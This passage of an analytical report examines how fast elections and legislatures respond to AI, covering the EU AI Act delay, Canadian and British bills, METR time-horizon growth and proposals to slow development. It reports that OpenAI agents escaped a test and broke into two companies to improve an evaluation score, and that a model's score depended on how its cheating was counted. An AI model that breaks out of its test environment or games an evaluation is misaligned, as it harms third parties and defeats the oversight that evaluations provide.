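On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and national governments gave final approval on June 29 (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The EU took eight months to postpone this part of the law, compared with 39 months to turn the original proposal into law.

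| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (hiring, credit, policing) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission said companies needed technical standards before they could comply. It had asked two private standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The delay therefore arose in large part because legislators had set a date for the duties but depended on others to work out what compliance meant.

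Industry pressure may have contributed too. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites reports that American and European technology firms lobbied for looser rules and that the US government raised concerns. The late standards gave those firms a credible argument for the looser rules they already wanted. The 2024 elections had also moved Parliament to the right, which probably made it easier to find a majority for the delay, but the standards would have been late regardless of the election result.

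*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes to the act are largely cosmetic and that the EU has postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. If so, companies will have a reason to ask for another postponement in 2027.

The EU has done more to regulate frontier AI than headlines about delay suggest. It did not postpone the duties it places on providers of general-purpose models, and the amendment strengthened the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the office's new powers to those of European competition regulators. The office can inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations.

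### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's Liberal government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics objected to the vagueness, and because the Liberals lacked a majority, opposition parties could hold up the bill in committee. The bill was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills.

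The bill lapsed because of a leadership crisis that had little to do with AI, not because voters rejected it. The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, but instead of bringing the act back, the new government introduced two narrower bills in June 2026. C-34 would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", for instance by having a protocol for users who talk about suicide. C-36, on privacy, would require organizations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst offenses, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

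C-36 is the government's third attempt to modernize decades-old privacy law. The bill never mentions artificial intelligence, and officials plan to address AI in regulations after it passes, according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use*. One commission would enforce both laws, but it doesn't exist yet. Officials expect setting it up to take 18 months, according to CityNews' *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). Even if Parliament passed the bills at the end of 2026, the commission would not be ready until about June 2028, six years after the government introduced its first AI bill.

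Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an AI safety advocate, said C-34 is an important first step if the government writes and applies the details well (Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). But C-34's duty to protect chatbot users is much narrower than a rule on how companies develop and test frontier models.

### The British promise of binding rules

Hansen recalls in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Few campaign promises about AI have been this specific. Labour then won a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons. Britain has no presidential veto, and by convention the unelected House of Lords does not block bills that a governing party promised in its manifesto.

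The government repeated the promise more cautiously in July 2024, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". A draft was due by the end of that year. About 20 months after the announcement, there was neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026 without a general election. Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the party conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks this overstates the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their material without a license, but that isn't a ban on training, and it doesn't make a model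 trained abroad safer.

On October 12 Narayan took a firmer line, promising to legislate "wherever necessary". Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, argued that laws achieve little without institutions that can enforce them, and gave the example of Britain's first four factory inspectors, appointed in 1833. Those inspectors had a law to enforce, whereas the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, depends on companies' cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, pointed this out in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), recommended filling ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a release.

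The closest the government has come to a binding rule is a clause it added to a cybersecurity bill on October 19, about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that many people see the incident as the reason for the clause. If they are right, one visible accident affected policy more in three months than a manifesto promise had in two years.

Descriptions of the clause differ widely. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. Miller, who runs technology at a security company, thinks it does too little. He describes it as a power to gather information after someone has lost control of an AI agent, and says that when MPs asked a minister for an example, the minister offered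 to write back later. The government still has to consult industry and write secondary legislation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*), so it is not yet clear how far the clause will reach in practice. The bill had not become law by early December.

Burnham has concentrated on an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants from it, including prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in Britain because American developers might withhold their models (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He said that having rules with "no one to regulate" was as bad as having companies and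 no rules.

Reynolds has a point about Britain's limited leverage, but the evidence for the threat is modest. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain missed some releases even though it had no binding frontier rules. If the AI Act explained the whole gap between Britain and the EU, it would account for only four releases in a hundred. Britain also has a company to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

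Parliament could act without the government, but this is unlikely. Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicts that the bill will make little progress because it lacks the government's support.

### What made the lag shorter or longer

Britain's inaction shows that having few points at which a bill can be blocked does not guarantee quick legislation. The US Congress has many more of them, yet it passed the tobacco law within eight months of the 2008 election, while Labour has passed no frontier AI law in the 29 months since it won power. The tobacco bill's supporters had spent years settling the text, and the election replaced a president who opposed it. In Britain, the government itself has held up legislation. Voters cannot punish Labour for this until the next general election,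 due by August 2029, when AI will compete with every other issue.

Accidents can bring action sooner, but how much depends on whether a remedy is ready. In 2011 German politicians could order specific reactors to close, and everyone knew what complying would involve. There is no equally simple response to an AI agent that escapes from a test, so the British government began with a power to investigate what had happened.

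A yes-or-no vote works best when the policy is to stop something. Austrians could refuse to start a nuclear plant, much as voters in Ohio could refuse data centers. A referendum on whether frontier AI should be "safe" would pass easily and leave all the difficult decisions to legislators and agencies. Delegating those decisions takes time, as Europe's missing AI standards show, but technical details written into a statute could be obsolete before they apply.

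### Why an average would mislead

The four completed lags in the table average about 30 months. Counting tobacco's lag from the Surgeon General's report instead of the 2008 election would raise the average to nearly 14 years. Both averages make elections look faster than they are because they leave out Canada and Britain, whose lags are still growing and may never end in a law.

The cases are also unusual because they have clear dates. In many countries a government adjusts its policy gradually, or voters lose interest before any decisive vote, and comparisons like this one rarely include such cases. Choosing a different nuclear referendum would also have changed the comparison. In 1980 Swedes voted on three options for eventually giving up nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline. Sweden closed two reactors early, but in 2010 its parliament voted to allow new ones to replace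 those still running.

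## The speed of AI progress and the political calendar

Whether a policy delay is too long depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime. Swedish politicians could reconsider nuclear power after 30 years because reactors had changed slowly. If Congress takes three years to pass an AI law, the law may apply to systems its drafters never saw.

### Two clocks

About 26 months separate the election of November 2026 from the next presidential inauguration. If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and a policy takes *L* months to take effect, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. Over 26 months, a measure that doubles every 7 months would double 3.7 times, growing by a factor of about 13. If it doubles every 4 months, it would double 6.5 times, growing by a factor of about 90.

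The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, finds that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

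The table applies these rates to the next inauguration and to two possible dates for the FRONTIER Act's safety plans.

| Time after the November 2026 election | *d* = 7 | *d* = 4 | *d* = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months (safety plans binding, earliest schedule) | 5 times | 19 times | 26 times |
| 26 months (next inauguration) | 13 times | 90 times | 149 times |
| 44 months (safety plans binding if a new president signs) | 78 times | 2,000 times | 4,800 times |

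From a starting point of 40 hours, growth by a factor of 13 would bring task length to about three months by January 2029, and a factor of 149 would bring it to about three years. Small errors in the doubling time *d* change the result a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an earlier METR estimate of 129 days per doubling, with a likely range of 104 to 158. Across that range alone, growth before the inauguration varies from a factor of about 30 to about 200.

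The doubling time may also change. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the factor by the inauguration would be about 4,600 instead of 149. If each took 10% longer, it would be about 50. AI's growing role in AI research is a reason to expect shorter doublings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. That investigation covered only one company.

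### How METR measures a task

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR uses the results to fit a curve for the agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing the task. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of finishing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 160-hour one.

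A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on any particular task may be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

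Long horizons are hard to measure because METR has few long tasks. In its January 2026 set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take more than eight hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range was 5 to 66 hours. How METR scores cheating can matter even more. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

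Witkin's broader complaint, in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are too few and unrepresentative, so the results are almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers. The November update addresses part of this complaint by adding longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Why longer tasks don't mean proportionally more harm

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The November update therefore included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, another research group, gave six models real tasks from its work, and none met its standard for employees, Hong (2026) reports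 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

OpenAI has measured the same gap in its own research. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That suggests a horizon of around three hours on real research, less than a tenth of METR's figure of a working week. If the ratio stayed the same, agents' performance on real work would trail their test results by a little over a year at the current pace, but would improve just as fast.

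Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. If so, the growth factors in the table are too high for real work. But progress at OpenAI was still quick. By October its agents succeeded at 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. In March they had succeeded less often on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at that lower rate more than doubled in seven months.

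A model that can do a job well affects few people until they start using it. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from building applications, which is slower, and adoption, which is slower still. It predicts that the largest economic and social effects will take decades. A hospital, for instance, may spend years testing a system and settling who is liable for its mistakes.

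Some harms can occur before adoption, though. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company had to buy anything from OpenAI to be at risk. Harm can also depend on a threshold. A model that can do 90% of the steps in a cyberattack may be harmless without an expert, while a slightly better one may not need the expert. A much smaller increase that crosses the threshold could therefore change more than growth of 13 times that doesn't.

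### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma with many inventions. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. American drivers began buying leaded gasoline in 1923, when experts still disagreed about the danger. When the evidence became overwhelming, refineries and car engines already relied on lead, and the final US ban for road vehicles took effect only in 1996.

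Another difficulty is that technology changes faster than law, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem." In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

If Congress legislated within weeks, it would keep up with AI better but know less about what it was regulating. Waiting for good evidence would lead to better rules, but the technology would already be harder to change. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

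### What voters lose when AI moves quickly

Instructions from voters can become outdated within days. METR published its findings about faster progress at Anthropic on November 5, 2026, two days after the midterms. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power. No candidate had campaigned on either discovery. Senators elected that month will not face voters again until November 2032. Even if the time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow about 1,250-fold by then. Nobody, including the voters choosing a senator, can usefully extrapolate that far.

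Policies can become outdated almost as quickly. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. In June 2026, about five months after the law took effect, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

Speed also makes it easier to regulate the wrong thing. Cantwell's proposed framework would have auditors check models before release. But the models that sped up Anthropic's research in 2026 were ones it hadn't released, so those checks would come too late to affect that use. Voters have the same problem, because they judge AI mostly by products they can try, and the most advanced models may be months ahead of those.

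The most serious loss of voter control is over decisions that later voters can't undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and no future Congress can take the copies back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), sufficiently powerful misaligned AI agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even on the earliest schedule, the FRONTIER Act's safety plans would not bind anyone until March 2028. Amodei may be wrong, and a warning about powerful AI also advertises the company that builds it, but voters could not react at an election before that period ended.

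### How speed can help voters

Rapid progress may also make voters harder to ignore. If AI changed slowly, each year's layoffs or increases in electricity bills might be too small to notice, and voters would have little reason to give the issue more weight. Sudden changes are easier to see and to blame on someone. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht expects very fast progress to limit itself to some extent, partly by provoking a public backlash.

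A scandal can greatly speed up legislation. In 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpacking industry. Senator Albert Beveridge introduced a meat inspection bill that May, and it became law on June 30 as part of an agriculture spending bill, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). But federal meat inspection had existed since 1891, so Congress could strengthen a system that already worked.

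The July break-ins had no comparable effect in Washington. On September 12, AI company leaders called for a slower pace, persuaded in part by the break-ins, and the White House accord followed on September 29. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after the appeal there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. A worse accident might produce a law within weeks, but possibly a bad one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

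### What a vote in 2028 is worth

Speed matters less if the most important choices about AI are still decades away, but forecasts differ by decades. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help, less than a year away. In early 2026, a post on an AI forum, *METR Time Horizons*, suggested a median of three years until AI matches people at most tasks. *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts transformative effects only over decades.

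The decisive period is the time when companies or governments make choices about AI that their successors can't easily reverse. The table shows how useful a vote in November 2028 could be if that period came in 2027, 2032 or 2045. The values are invented, and the most useful case is set to 100.

| Decisive period | What the 2028 vote can still do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Decide who deals with the consequences | 0 |
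| 2032 | Choose the president for the three years beforehand, and part of Congress | 100 |
| 2045 | Choose one of five presidents elected beforehand, and set precedents | 20 |

In the 2027 case, voters have already chosen their leaders and can influence them only by other means, such as protest or the threat of losing in 2028. A federal law signed in March 2027 would help a little, because the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would apply at once. In the 2032 case, a law signed in mid-2029 could put safety plans and outside assessors in place by the end of 2030, and voters could change Congress again in 2030. If the decisive period came in 2045, voters would have time to learn from mistakes, and a rushed law could do more damage than a late one.

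A voter who gives the three dates chances of 30%, 40% and 30% should value the 2028 vote at 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 46. With chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, the value falls to 22. Only someone nearly certain that 2027 is decisive should treat the next presidential election as irrelevant, and such certainty is hard to justify because forecasts have erred in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that AI's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast looked much too low. Naam, however, finds that well-known forecasts of an imminent takeoff have overestimated what AI can do in real research.

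### Laws that can keep up

Congress could try to solve the problem with one comprehensive law. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht doubts that governments are ready to write one. The EU's AI Act supports this doubt, since its first draft lacked the chapter on general-purpose models that now matters most. A detailed law passed early can fit later AI badly, and veto points then make it hard to amend. But veto points also mean that the next chance to pass a law may be years away, which is a reason not to wait for perfect information. Leicht's objection applies more strongly to detailed technical duties than to laws that let rules change as AI does.

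The most direct way to do this is to delegate power to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act would by letting the Commerce Department license assessors and issue emergency orders. An agency can still cause delays. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that if only three firms qualify as assessors and each appointment takes nine months, the delay could work like a ban. To reduce this risk, the bill would require a yearly review of whether there are enough assessors. Delegation also means voters control the rules less directly, mainly through their choice of president.

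A law with an automatic trigger imposes stricter duties once a model passes a set threshold. Elected representatives could therefore debate the response calmly, before an emergency. Fist and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research would pose severe risks. Past those thresholds, the government would give companies incentives to shift resources toward making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

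Measurement is the weak point of capability triggers. If a law had set its trigger at a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen far below it under one way of scoring cheating and far above it under another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed rules spelled out the override of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would need. A simpler trigger, such as computing power or a confirmed escape from a test, would be easier to apply but might miss important dangers.

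Expiry dates force Congress to revisit a law, which helps if the law has become outdated, but they also favor whoever gains when it lapses. If safety duties expire after three years, their opponents only have to stop a renewal, whereas supporters of a temporary federal block on state AI laws have to find the votes to extend it. Congress could make the duties permanent and the block temporary, which would give companies that want national rules a reason to help update them.

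Reporting duties do most to ease the Collingridge dilemma because they provide information while there is still time to use it. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI wants labs to regularly publish measures of how much AI speeds up their own research. At the current doubling time, the time horizon would triple in the six months between risk reports, so incident reports may matter more. Reports also help voters only if voters can read them, and Anthropic had METR redact some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

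### Slowing development

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI down. A week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

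The case for preparing early is that companies and governments may fail to coordinate during an emergency (thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government would need little further preparation to require American companies to slow down. That may be true in practice, but a company could challenge such an order in court.

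David Sacks answered Amodei's September call for a slower pace by telling the labs to "go ahead", since Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and needed nobody's permission (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)). This is a fair challenge to companies that keep releasing models while asking for restraint. But each lab may prefer that all of them slow down and still gain customers by continuing while the others wait. Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. At the current pace, the time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

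On November 30, Amodei proposed making such restraint compulsory. The plan includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, outside tests, independent evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block unsafe models (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)). Its most novel part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, and an agency could extend that wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety research.

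If a wait added two or three months to every doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would grow by a factor of 15 to 25 by the 2029 inauguration, instead of 149. The real effect would probably be much smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. But the wait would be long compared with the current pace. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. With such a wait, a model finished in July might not have been available for research until after its successor was complete.

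In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It would take at least four to six waits to delay progress by one year, even if each delayed it by its full length. Amodei puts America's lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so a year's delay would be at least as long as the lead. He proposes protecting the lead with chip export controls and better defenses against model theft while seeking an international agreement, which Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join.

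Others consider the plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wrote the House version of Bernie Sanders's bill, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei says a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, often by putting competitors at a disadvantage. Sacks sees Amodei's plan as an obvious case, because large labs can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits while firms with many small, customized models can't. Vice President JD Vance said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says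 JD Vance*.

The 1906 meat law shows why the suspicion is reasonable. The biggest packers had supported federal inspection for years because it reopened European markets. They defeated Beveridge's plan to make packers pay for the inspections, and smaller rivals had to meet the new rules too. But the public also wanted inspection, so the packers' support didn't make it a bad policy.

The charge that regulation protects incumbents fits some AI proposals better than others. Licensing every developer would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from newcomers. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply only to the largest developers, so startups wouldn't bear the cost of complying. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leading labs most and give others time to catch up, unless they had to wait too. Exempting smaller developers also carries a risk, because people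 can download some small models and remove their safeguards.
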